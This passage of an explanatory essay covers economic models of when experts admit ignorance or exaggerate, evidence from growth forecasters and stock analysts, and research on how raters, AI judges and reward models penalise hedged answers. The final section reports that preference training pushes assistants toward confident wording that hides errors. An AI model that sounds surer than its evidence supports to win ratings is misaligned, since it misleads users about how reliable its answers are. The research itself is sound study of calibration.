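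Backus and Little argue that the threat isn't credible. They require experts with identical incentives to behave identically, and the regulator to respect this even when drawing conclusions from a surprise. Good and bad experts without an answer have the same chance of guessing right, so neither has more reason to guess, and the regulator can't tell from a wrong guess which kind of expert made it. They add that people have endless private information, such as what they had for breakfast, and that observers shouldn't infer it from a message when it doesn't affect the incentive to send that message. They call an equilibrium that meets these requirements a Markov sequential equilibrium.

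The restriction applies only when the incentives are exactly equal, and Backus and Little acknowledge that tiny differences could allow many more equilibria. They reply that anyone who predicts different behaviour from the two kinds of expert should say what makes them different. That is reasonable to ask of a theorist, but real clients may well think worse of a confident mistake than of an admission. The result therefore better supports the claim that checking answers often fails than the claim that it always does.

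### Checking whether anyone could have known

Now suppose the regulator never learns whether the chemical is harmful but does learn, perhaps from another scientist's review of the evidence, whether the literature could have settled the question. Backus and Little call this difficulty validation. It separates the two kinds of uninformed expert because only the good ones know what the review will find.

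A good expert facing an unanswerable question can safely say "I don't know", because the review will confirm that nobody could have known, and the expert's reputation will stay at 50%. If the same expert claimed to know that the chemical is harmful, the review would expose the bluff even if the claim turned out to be true. The regulator can now credibly treat bluffing as a sign of a bad expert, because bad experts have more reason to bluff.

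Bad experts take a risk whether they guess or say "I don't know". If they say "I don't know", there is a 20% chance that the question was answerable, which reveals them as bad, and an 80% chance that they keep a reputation of 50%, so their reputation averages 40%. If they guess, there is a 20% chance that the question was answerable and the regulator takes them for good experts, and an 80% chance that the review exposes them, so the average is only 20%. Bad experts therefore admit their ignorance too.

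In general, everyone is honest if (1 − e)g is at least as large as e, or

e ≤ g / (1 + g)

If half of the experts are good, this check can keep bad experts fully honest only when at most a third of the questions are answerable. The limit rises with the share of good experts, because someone who admits not knowing is then more likely to be a good expert. But it stays below one half even if nearly all experts are good, so this check alone won't make bad experts fully honest in a field where most questions have answers.

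Good experts still admit their ignorance in such a field, as long as one answer isn't far more likely than the other beforehand. If half of the questions are answerable, bad experts say "I don't know" half the time and otherwise guess. If 80% are answerable, bad experts always guess, so only good experts say "I don't know". Backus and Little compare the first setting, with hard questions and capable people, to an academic conference, and the second to an organisation's everyday business.

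Easier questions can even lead to worse decisions. In the example, the regulator's expected loss is 0.20 when a third of the questions are answerable and 0.21 when half are. Good experts know the answer more often in the second case, but bad experts have started to guess, so the regulator can't fully trust anyone who claims to know.

Backus and Little show that these results also hold when competence and difficulty vary continuously instead of falling into two categories. In this version, a regulator checks both the answer and the question's difficulty. With a 60% chance of harm, honesty is possible if at least 29% of questions are too hard for any expert.

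### How much experts care about the decision

If the regulator checks only how difficult the question was, it never learns whether the answer was right. An expert who knows the chemical is harmful, and who cares only about reputation, then gains nothing by saying "harmful" rather than "safe". Backus and Little (2020) prove in *Supplemental Information for “I Don’t Know”* that the regulator learns nothing about the chemical in this case.

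Caring even slightly about the decision closes this gap, and most experts probably do care. The expert in the example, for instance, might breathe the chemical. The regulator could also check both the question's difficulty and the expert's answer. Bad experts who guess then succeed only if the question is answerable and their guess is right, and everyone is honest as long as no more than 45% of questions are answerable, up from a third.

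Experts who care enough about the decision will be honest under any system, because bluffing leads to bad rules. Backus and Little define the expert's payoff as reputation plus a weight times the quality of the decision, with reputation and quality each measured from 0 to 1. The table applies their formulas to the example and shows the smallest weight that makes every expert honest.

| Questions that are answerable | No check | Check on the answer | Check on difficulty |
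|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 | 2.1 | Any positive weight |
| 50% | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 5.2 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

Without a check on difficulty, experts will admit ignorance only if they care at least twice as much about the decision as about their reputation. That seems a lot to ask of a consultant whose next contract depends on looking competent. But when most questions are answerable, checking difficulty works less well than checking the answer, because it will probably expose a bad expert who says "I don't know". Even then, if experts care too little about the decision for all of them to be honest, good experts still admit their ignorance when difficulty is checked, while nobody does with a check on the answer or no check at all.

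Organisations can check how hard a question is, for example by asking a second expert whether the evidence is solid, without asking for an answer. Academic referees do something similar when they judge whether a study's design could answer its question. Backus and Little think their findings favour research labs, where experts manage other experts, over teams whose managers can judge only the results.

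### When experts pretend to know less

Experts can also be tempted to hide what they know. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) models an expert who can give either a blanket recommendation, such as "have the treatment", or a conditional one, such as "have the treatment only if you develop this symptom". The treatment is right for half of all patients. The symptom the expert names predicts who will benefit only if the expert is competent, and neither the patient nor the expert knows whether that is the case.

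In one of Davies's cases, a quarter of experts are competent, and their conditional advice leads to the right decision 90% of the time. Incompetent experts are right half the time. The patient should therefore prefer conditional advice, which is right 60% of the time overall, to blanket advice, which is right 50% of the time.

Conditional advice is a risk for the expert. If it works, the expert's reputation rises from 25% to 37.5%, and if it fails, the reputation drops to 6%. The average is still 25%. Blanket advice keeps the reputation at 25% whether or not it works, because it is right equally often whoever gives it. The patient can't blame the expert for leaving out the symptom, since the patient doesn't know which symptoms matter.

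The choice therefore depends on how the expert values reputation. If each extra point of reputation is worth the same, the expert loses nothing on average by taking the risk, and so gives the better advice. If a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps, the expert may prefer to say less. Davies considers a case where the value of a reputation is proportional to its square root. In that case, the expert leaves out the condition if a perfect reputation is worth more than about three times as much as one correct decision.

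Davies remarks that competent experts in this model "pretend to be ignorant", and attributes the difference from Backus and Little's result to how competence is defined. Backus and Little define a competent expert as one who can tell whether a question has an answer, and who finds the answer if it exists. Because only competent experts ever have answers, having none looks bad, so experts claim to know too much. In Davies's model the question always has an answer, and competent and incompetent experts alike have a condition to offer, but only the competent experts' condition works. Keeping quiet about it therefore doesn't look bad, while offering it invites a test, so experts claim to know too little.

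Backus and Little also assume that experts know how good they are, whereas Davies's main model assumes they don't. In a variant, Davies considers experts who know their own competence and lose their job if their reputation falls below its starting level. Incompetent experts then copy competent ones. Apart from one borderline case, either everyone gives conditional advice or, if the job is valuable enough, the model has no equilibrium. Davies concludes that the main result survives, but this variant never predicts that experts will settle on blanket advice, so the result seems to depend on experts being unsure of their own competence.

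In both models, it is better to hire an expert for a single job, with no prospect of another. Backus and Little suggest paying such an expert a flat fee, which makes it easier to say "I don't know". In Davies's model, an expert who will lose the job whatever happens has no reputation left to protect, and so tells the patient what the condition is.

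## Do human experts exaggerate, and do listeners reward them for it?

Economists have tested these models mainly on macroeconomic forecasters and stock analysts, because both groups publish numbers that anyone can later compare with the outcome. Many of the tests find exaggeration, but they show less clearly whether it is deliberate. The evidence on whether listeners reward it is mixed.

### How exaggeration shows in a forecaster's record

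The usual test is whether forecasts are correlated with their errors (forecast minus outcome). Honest forecasts aren't, because a forecaster whose high forecasts tended to be too high could have been more accurate by lowering them. Exaggeration makes the correlation positive, and shading makes it negative.

The example of the economist with the order books shows roughly how large the effect is. The prior is 2% growth, and growth averages 3% in years with similar evidence.

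| Behaviour | Forecast | Average error | Distance from the prior | Error ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.00% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Exaggerating, as in the contest | 3.24% | +0.24 | 1.24 | 0.19 |
| Shading, for a naive audience | 2.50% | −0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |

The last column is the slope of a line fitted through many years of such forecasts and errors. Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, give the general formula:

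slope = 1 − (weight the private evidence deserves ÷ weight the forecaster gives it)

A slope of 0.5 therefore means that the forecaster gives private evidence twice the weight it deserves.

A slope of zero doesn't prove that forecasters are honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that the coarse "high" or "low" forecasts in their reputation model are also uncorrelated with the forecast errors.

### Growth forecasts

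Marinovic and colleagues studied 1,318 forecasts of US economic growth for the years 1972 to 2004, which Business Week magazine published at the end of each year. The number of forecasters grew from about 20 to more than 60 over that period. The correlation between forecasts and errors was +0.41, which is a clear sign of exaggeration.

They also estimated that the forecasters' private evidence was poor, with errors whose variance was about 6.5 times that of growth itself. An honest forecaster would have given it a weight of only 0.13, but these forecasters gave it 0.27. If private evidence pointed to growth four points above the common expectation, an honest forecaster would predict growth about half a point above that expectation, while these forecasters would predict more than a full point above it.

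With evidence this weak, the pure contest model predicts a weight of 0.32, so the forecasts were closer to that model's prediction than to honest forecasts. Marinovic and colleagues attribute the difference between 0.32 and the forecasters' 0.27 to a concern for reputation. They estimate this concern at about a third of the strength needed to make the forecasts honest, and they can't rule out that it is zero.

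This evidence is limited because the 1,318 forecasts can be compared with only 33 growth figures, and everyone who forecasts a given year faces the same surprises. The estimates also assume that each year's growth is an independent draw from the same distribution, which Marinovic and colleagues admit may not be realistic.

### Stock analysts

Company earnings provide many more outcomes. Chen and Jiang collected 1,367,599 forecasts of quarterly earnings, made between 1985 and 2001 by 5,306 analysts covering 3,195 firms. In place of the prior, they used the consensus, an average of the forecasts other analysts had already published, weighted toward recent ones. The slope was 0.19, so on average analysts gave their private evidence about 23% more weight than they should have.

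The average combines two opposite errors, because analysts exaggerated good news and understated bad news. For every extra 10 cents by which a forecast exceeded the consensus, it overestimated earnings by a further 7.5 cents. For every extra 10 cents by which a forecast fell below the consensus, earnings were about 11.4 cents lower, so these forecasts weren't low enough.

Chen and Jiang also counted how often forecasts overshot, meaning that actual earnings were closer to the consensus than the forecast was, or on the other side of the consensus. Honest forecasts should overshoot half the time. Overall, 50.6% of forecasts did, but the rate was 67% for those above the consensus and 41% for those below it.

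Some of this is optimism, which has causes other than the wish to look well informed. Analysts may want to please the managers of the companies they cover, who can give them information and hire their employers as investment bankers. Chen and Jiang found that analysts leaned further towards good news when their employers did investment banking for the company. Optimism raises the overshooting rate for forecasts above the consensus and lowers it for forecasts below, so averaging the two rates removes much of its effect. The average is 54%, which still indicates some exaggeration.

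Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, designed a test that accounts for analysts' systematic optimism or pessimism, the information they have in common, and unexpected events that affect a whole industry's earnings. They too found that analysts overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite this result and an earlier one by Eric Zitzewitz as support for their contest theory.

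Analysts may behave differently when they advise people to buy or sell a share. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, concluded that analysts keep their recommendations too close to the consensus, especially at larger brokerages. They inferred this from share prices, which react more strongly when a new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves towards it. If investors know that analysts dislike standing out, they should take a bold recommendation as a sign of strong evidence. But investors who are just impressed by boldness would react the same way, so this test is less direct than comparing forecasts with earnings.

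### Strategy or honest mistake?

A positive slope could reflect either strategy or sincere overconfidence, and honest overreaction seems to be common. In *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) found that individual professional forecasters typically overreact to news about the economy and financial markets.

Chen and Jiang tried to separate the two explanations using analysts' ability. They measured ability by how often an analyst's forecast was on the same side of the consensus as actual earnings. Exaggerating doesn't affect this measure, because it moves a forecast further from the consensus without moving it to the other side.

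They reasoned that analysts become overconfident when they credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck. If so, analysts with good records should exaggerate more, and true ability should make no difference among analysts with equal records. But if analysts exaggerate strategically, they know how good they are, and the less able should exaggerate more because they are less likely to stay in the profession and have less reputation to lose.

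Among analysts of equal ability, those with better records exaggerated more, which fits both explanations. Among analysts with equal records, the less able exaggerated much more, which Chen and Jiang take as evidence of strategy. For forecasts above the consensus, the slope was 0.79 higher for an analyst at the 25th percentile of ability than for one at the 75th.

Honest mistakes could also produce this result. Suppose two analysts have equally good records, one through skill and the other, who is less able, through luck, and both believe they are skilled. They will give their evidence the same weight, but the less able analyst's evidence is less reliable, so that analyst exaggerates more without meaning to mislead.

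Chen and Jiang's evidence on incentives is more persuasive. Analysts exaggerated more when they covered heavily traded shares, where a striking forecast can earn their employer more in commissions. They weighted evidence more accurately early in their careers, when a bad mistake most damages a reputation, and shortly before a company announced its earnings, when people are more likely to remember the forecast. Overconfidence could explain this pattern only if it rose and fell with these incentives.

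Other findings fit the strategic explanation less well. Marinovic and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Ehrbeck and Waldmann, in which the forecasters who changed their forecasts most had the largest errors. Anyone trying to pass for a good forecaster should therefore have made small changes, but the forecasters' changes tended to be too large.

### Random noise can look like exaggeration

Forecasters might also fail the test without being strategic or overconfident. Clements (2018), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, shows that any random noise unrelated to the outcome makes high forecasts too high and low forecasts too low.

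Suppose the economist in the example honestly works out the best forecast each year but then adds random noise with a standard deviation of half a point. The honest forecasts have a variance of 0.5 and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The slope is the noise's share of the total variance, 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 0.33. This economist isn't trying to impress anyone but appears to exaggerate more than a contestant who wants to win.

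The noise can have causes other than carelessness. Clements shows that it can arise when forecasters use different statistical models or hold different views about long-run growth. It can also arise when forecasters fear different kinds of error. An economist who would be more embarrassed to miss a rise in inflation than to predict one that never came will forecast high, while colleagues with other fears will not.

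Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own estimate. Their model assumes that all forecasters start from the same prior. If they don't, their forecasts will differ more than their private evidence alone would explain, and the estimate of exaggeration may be too high.

Currency forecasts show how hard it is to separate the explanations. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt studied monthly forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar, mostly from investment banks, over three decades up to 2024. In about half of their error-based tests, they found neither herding nor exaggeration, and most of the rest pointed to exaggeration. Forecasters also overreacted when they changed their forecasts, and did so more in longer-range forecasts. The overreaction was statistically significant for one of the nine currencies in one-month forecasts, five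 in three-month forecasts and all nine in six-month forecasts.

Allayioti and Garratt attribute differences among forecasters mainly to differing views and noise. The contest model also predicts more exaggeration at longer horizons if private evidence about the distant future is weaker, so this pattern doesn't settle the question.

### What happens when forecasters are anonymous

If forecasters exaggerate to impress the public, they should stop when their forecasts are anonymous. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, publishes its members' forecasts under code numbers. The economist Dean Croushore explained in 1993 that anonymity was meant to encourage people to give their best forecasts. He expected some to take more extreme positions, because they could say what they believed without pressure to agree with everyone else.

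Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous survey were even more spread out than those in Business Week. If anonymity removes exaggeration, the anonymous forecasts should have been less spread out. The result fits Croushore's idea that anonymity removes caution, but a wide spread may also reflect noise or differing evidence.

Clements (2015), in *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?*, applied Bernhardt and colleagues' test to the anonymous survey's forecasts of annual growth and inflation. These forecasters also tended to exaggerate their differences, except in their shortest-range forecasts, where they tended to herd. But in the 2018 paper, which used the survey's quarterly forecasts from 1981 to 2013, Clements found little evidence of concerted herding or exaggeration and thought individual noise was a likely reason the forecasters disagreed.

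Anonymity may also change less than it seems. Industry experts cited by Marinovic and colleagues say that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same numbers they prepared for clients. Preparing a second, more honest forecast takes effort and brings no reward. It could also reveal to the survey's editor that the public forecast was strategic.

The two surveys also differ on age and experience. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that forecasters in Business Week made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. Lamont took this as a sign that reputation was affecting their forecasts. The pattern is the reverse of Prendergast and Stole's model, in which people start out bold and become cautious, but it fits the idea that people grow bolder as they learn how good they are, or have less to lose.

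*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated Lamont's test on the anonymous survey and contradicted his results. This might mean that experienced forecasters are bold only when the public can see their names. The paper itself points to a difference in the surveys' methods and suggests that a more general theory could explain both results.

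### An experiment with nested balls

Researchers can't see the private evidence behind a real forecast, so they infer exaggeration from the results. In a laboratory, they can control the evidence. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2018) used balls with a coloured shell, which represented the expert's evidence, and a hidden core, which represented the truth.

There are two urns of ten balls each. In the informative urn, each ball's shell is the same colour as its core. In the uninformative urn, the shell's colour doesn't help predict the core's. A computer picks an urn with equal probability and draws a ball from it. One player, the reporter, learns the shell's colour but not which urn the ball came from, and reports a colour to another player, the evaluator. The evaluator then sees the core and estimates the probability that the ball came from the informative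 urn. The reporter earns one euro times that probability, minus a fixed fee, so reporters want to look well informed. Evaluators earn more for accurate estimates.

The core is always more likely to be blue. Reporters who see a blue shell must report it truthfully, but they can choose in advance whether to report an orange shell truthfully or call it blue. The only possible lie therefore agrees with the prior, so the experiment tests the theory in which experts play safe and could not have detected exaggeration.

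When eight of the ten cores in each urn are blue, lying earns a reporter a higher average rating than telling the truth, provided the evaluator trusts every report. The two urns together contain seven balls with orange shells, and four of those have blue cores, so a reporter who sees an orange shell knows that "blue" is more likely to match the core. Telling the truth earns an average rating of 29%, and lying earns 38%. When only six cores in each urn are blue, a ball with an orange shell usually has an orange core, so telling the truth earns 44% and lying earns 22%.

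The researchers programmed some computerised evaluators to trust every report. With these evaluators, reporters chose the truthful plan 65% of the time when honesty earned more. When lying earned more, they chose it less often, but still 34% of the time, even after plenty of practice. With human evaluators, the figure was 37%.

Meloso and colleagues think reporters and evaluators more likely had trouble learning how the other side behaved than that some reporters disliked lying. About 30% of the reporters who faced human evaluators were truthful in most rounds whatever the incentive, which could reflect a dislike of lying, while 41% lied in most rounds and 15% switched depending on which paid better. But when lying paid, reporters were no more honest with people than with computers, even though a lie to a computer misleads nobody.

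The evaluators also departed from the theory. When eight cores are blue, the only equilibrium is one where reporters always say "blue". A report of "blue" then contains no information, and the evaluator should give a rating of 50% whether or not it matches the core. Since some reporters were truthful, the best ratings would have differed slightly from 50%.

| Report | Core | Rating in equilibrium | Best rating, given what reporters did | Actual average rating |
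|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Blue | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| Blue | Orange | 50% | 44% | 30% |

Evaluators rewarded right answers about as much as they should have but punished wrong answers far too heavily. They also gave more weight to accuracy when eight cores were blue than when six were, although reporters lied more often with eight blue cores and accuracy therefore revealed less about them. The median evaluator rated reporters as if 65% were truthful when eight cores were blue and 50% when six were.

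Meloso and colleagues reproduced this behaviour with a simple model in which evaluators mistake accuracy for honesty. Someone who says "blue" every time is right 80% of the time when eight cores are blue. An evaluator who sees so many correct reports may conclude that the reporters are honest, and then treat a wrong report as strong evidence of a bad urn.

By judging reporters too harshly for being wrong, evaluators made lying less rewarding. The average ratings imply that a reporter with an orange shell could expect a rating of about 45% for lying and 35% for telling the truth. If evaluators had drawn the best inferences from what reporters did, the gap would have been about 22 points instead of 10.

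The evaluators in this experiment punished errors that a careful listener would have largely excused, so a wrong guess may hurt real experts more than Backus and Little suggest. They argue that it should hurt an uninformed expert no more than admitting ignorance. The experiment gave people no way to say "I don't know", though, so it can't show whether they would have said it.

### When boldness pays

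In psychology, the confidence heuristic is the habit of taking an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge. The reporters in the experiment could only name a colour, so they could not sound more or less sure of it. Evaluators also saw the core before giving a rating, so they could judge the answer by its accuracy.

Investors often have to act on advice before anyone can check it. Chen and Jiang cite studies by Lys and Sohn and by Irvine, which found that earnings forecasts further from the consensus have larger effects on share prices and trading. They also cite press reports that employers often tie analysts' pay to the commissions from this trading. An analyst can therefore profit from a bold forecast before the company reports its earnings, even if it turns out to be wrong.

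Investors may be reasonable to react this way. In Chen and Jiang's data, more able analysts tended to stray further from the consensus, although the correlation was only 0.18. Marinovic and colleagues cite a study by Clement and Tse in which bold earnings forecasts were more accurate than those that followed the crowd. A bold forecast can contain useful evidence and still exaggerate it, so investors should pay attention to it but discount it.

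There are signs that investors don't discount analysts' exaggeration enough. Chen and Jiang cite Diether, Malloy and Scherbina's finding that the shares analysts disagree about most tend to earn lower returns afterwards, as would happen if exaggerated good news had pushed their prices too high. This evidence is indirect, since analysts can disagree for many other reasons.

A good track record can make exaggeration more profitable, even though track records should help listeners recognise exaggerators. Investors judge analysts' ability partly by their past accuracy, and they trade more on forecasts from analysts they respect. Chen and Jiang found that analysts with good records exaggerated more than equally able colleagues with worse ones, and that trading volume had a stronger effect on analysts with good records.

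Employers, too, may reward analysts for something other than accuracy. Marinovic and colleagues cite Hong and Kubik, who found that more optimistic analysts had more successful careers than equally accurate colleagues. This reward is for optimism rather than for sounding well informed, so a boldly pessimistic analyst might not receive it.

Competition among advisers can also either increase or reduce distortion. The growth forecasts in Business Week look much like entries in a contest for the closest forecast. But Marinovic and colleagues also cite a study by Hong and Kacperczyk, who used brokerage mergers to test the effect of having fewer competing analysts. They found less optimistic bias where there was more competition. Rivals may make it harder for an analyst to keep misleading clients in one direction, but a prize for the closest forecast still encourages each analyst to stand out.

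## Do people and reward models prefer AI answers that sound sure?

Investors and evaluators don't always reward human experts for boldness, and the evidence on AI assistants is also mixed. An assistant's wording has several audiences: raters and reward models during training, the language models that researchers often use as judges, and users deciding whether to rely on the answers. Most of these audiences penalize hedging, but there is little sign that they reward words that stress certainty.

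### Hedges and boosters before and after preference training

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues asked nine assistants from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic 284 multiple-choice questions. They used 49 prompts, most of which asked the model to show how certain it was, and collected 125,244 answers. They read the answers, listed phrases that signalled doubt (hedges) or certainty (boosters), and wrote search patterns to count them. They checked random samples by hand and repeated the process six times, until the patterns were more than 90% accurate. The final list had 105 hedges and 76 boosters.

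About 65% of answers included a hedge or a booster when the prompt asked for a sign of certainty, compared with no more than 5% when it contained only the question. Across all the prompts that asked for more than a bare answer, 20% of answers contained boosters and 14% contained hedges, and six of the nine assistants clearly favoured boosters. Answers with boosters were right only 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with hedges and 25% for random guessing.

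Zhou and colleagues then compared models from different stages of training. OpenAI's GPT-3 family was the most useful because it included a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a version with preference training. The first two used more hedges than boosters, while the preference-trained version used more boosters. Meta's Llama 2 models showed a similar shift, although the smallest assistant still used more hedges than boosters. The Llama comparison also can't separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning, since those assistants had gone through both.

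To see whether a reward model could have caused the shift, Zhou and colleagues tested one published by the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings with boosters 0.82, and openings with hedges −1.86. No reply named a city, so correctness could not have affected the scores.

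The order of these scores is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them, because the scored replies break off before the answer and so are unlike the texts a reward model learns from. A score difference is supposed to predict how often raters prefer one reply to another. If these gaps did that accurately, raters would choose a plain opening over a hedged one 99.7% of the time.

### What the raters chose

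Zhou and colleagues also examined four datasets that OpenAssistant used to train this reward model. Each dataset contains pairs of texts, with one text in each pair labeled as preferred.

| | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| With boosters | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| With hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Both hedges and boosters were slightly more common in the rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with boosters. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with boosters. The reward model also scored plain texts highest and hedged texts lowest.

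In these data, raters punished hedging but did not reward boosting, which is a narrower finding than the common claim that raters prefer confident answers. An assistant could therefore improve its ratings by deleting "I think" but not by adding "certainly". Its answers would still sound confident, because users rely on plain statements about as much as on boosted ones.

This may also explain why the preference-trained assistants used so many boosters. When a prompt requires a sign of certainty, an assistant can't give a plain answer, and boosters are the highest-scoring option left. Without that requirement, the same training would favour plain answers, which the assistants nearly always gave.

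The raters' dislike of hedges was mild. A 9% difference corresponds to a gap of at most about 0.2 in a reward model's score, while the gap in OpenAssistant's model was 5.9. But training can magnify even a mild preference.

### Hedged answers are wrong more often

The raters may have had a good reason to reject hedged texts. Assistants hedge more when they are wrong, so a rater who only wants correct answers will tend to choose unhedged ones. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers.

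Suppose a rater compares a hedged answer with an unhedged one, always recognises a right answer, and tosses a coin if both are right or both are wrong. At these error rates, and if the two answers are right or wrong independently, only the unhedged answer will be right 38% of the time, and only the hedged answer 14% of the time. The rater will toss a coin the remaining 47% of the time, and so will choose the unhedged answer 62% of the time overall, even with no dislike of hedges.

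The real effect is probably smaller, because two answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, and some of the texts in the datasets were summaries or conversation, which may have no single right answer. But a preference for truth could still explain all of the raters' mild bias against hedges. Zhou and colleagues did not control for correctness in their count, so it can't show that the raters disliked hedging itself.

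The absence of a hedge is also not a good sign that an answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Using how sure an answer sounded to predict whether it was right gave an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

Raters and developers might also mark hedges down to stop an assistant from hedging everything, since an answer that commits to nothing can't be proved wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, includes a penalty for this reason. Each description can contain some hedges without penalty, and longer descriptions can contain more. Each hedge over the limit cuts the reward by about 10%, and five cut it by 39%.

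To find out whether people dislike hedging itself, or reward models penalize it, researchers have to vary the wording while keeping the answer the same, or at least check separately which answers are right.

### Confident wording hides errors from raters

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, checked correctness separately from overall quality. They asked five language models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, or to use simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the texts from 1 to 5, another looked for specific kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex each text was. This gave 7,200 annotations of 1,500 texts. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error.

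The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive texts than in cautious ones. The cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than texts written without instructions about tone, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. These comparisons exclude refusals to answer, which rose from 3.5% to 24% when the models had to sound uncertain.

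Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings, but this may be because better texts sound more assertive, not because the tone raised the ratings. The instructions provide somewhat better evidence. Telling a model to be assertive raised its ratings slightly, while telling it to be cautious produced the worst-rated texts of all. Zhou and colleagues' data show a similar pattern, in which hedging hurt more than boosting helped. But the instructions also changed the texts' content, so tone may not explain the whole difference.

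Hosking and colleagues also used a separate set of 900 texts to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors had much less effect. As a test, they sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rated these texts as less factual, even though their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request. Their general impression of each text seems to have influenced how they judged the details.

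These findings make it less likely that raters prefer answers without hedges only because they prefer the truth. Raters who overlook factual errors, and give little weight to the ones they find, can't be choosing mainly on correctness. The study used old models, but the weakness it found was in the human raters. Developers can reduce it by hiring experts or giving raters time to check facts.

### AI judges

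*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers that people had already marked as right or wrong and worded each in a plain, a boosted and a hedged version, without changing the answer itself. It then gave five language models the question, the correct answer and one version, and asked them to judge whether that version was right. The table shows how often each judge accepted right answers written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model.

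| Judge | Plain | Boosted | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

Four of the five judges accepted fewer right answers when the answers contained hedges, and none accepted more when the answers contained boosters. GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting wrong answers rose from 82.1% to 88.6% when they were hedged, but only because it rejected hedged answers more often, whether they were right or wrong.

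The judges also chose between a right and a wrong response to the same instruction. When both responses were plain, GPT-4o chose the right one 93.3% of the time and Llama-3-8B 77.0%. When only the right response contained a hedge, these figures fell to 88.3% and 46.8%, which put Llama-3-8B slightly below chance. Hedging both responses barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy.

Nine people who could see the correct answers did the first task on a sample of 100 answers. They were 87.3% accurate on plain and boosted versions and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones. The test was small, but it suggests that people can ignore hedges when they know the right answer. Raters who compare answers for preference training often don't know it, so they have more reason to go by the wording.

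All five judges date from 2023 and 2024. The larger ones mostly changed their verdicts less, which is some reason to expect newer judges to be fairer to hedged answers. But GPT-4o's large drop shows that more capable models aren't always fairer.

### Current reward models

Newer reward models still have this problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning questions in *One Bias After Another*. They compared answers that began "The answer is" with the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model would score a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

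All five models fell short of this. Adding the hedge to the right answer made them 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to score it above a wrong one. They also usually scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge, even though the hedged version would have misled users less.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | How often it prefers the hedged version of a wrong answer (range over four sets of questions) |
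|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 27–39% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 6–63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 3–24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 1–10% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 2–10% |

The OpenAssistant model, the one Zhou and colleagues had tested, lost the least accuracy, partly because it wasn't very accurate to begin with. But it also preferred plain versions less consistently than most of the newer models did, so the bias against hedges has probably grown stronger. Skywork-Llama-8B, which topped a leading ranking of reward models at the time, scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged right one nearly three quarters of the time on mathematics questions. Only AllenAI's model, on one set of trivia questions, usually preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer.

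The two versions contain the same answer, so a preference for truth can't explain these results. Fein and colleagues also found and removed the direction in each model's internal activity that separates hedged answers from plain ones. The penalty for hedging a right answer almost disappeared, while the models' average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. If the penalty had made the models more accurate, removing it should have lowered that figure.

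The experiment used only one fairly strong hedge, on questions with definite answers. Reward models may penalize a mild "probably" less, and the same may be true of doubt about a medical diagnosis. Fein and colleagues do cite a related finding by Leng and colleagues, who attached numerical confidence ratings to answers instead of hedges.

Reward models may also exaggerate the preferences they learn from people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), models trained on preference data disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of evaluations. On average, superficial features of an answer correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences but at −0.12 with people's. This could help explain why the raters in Zhou and colleagues' data leaned only slightly against hedges while reward models penalise them heavily.

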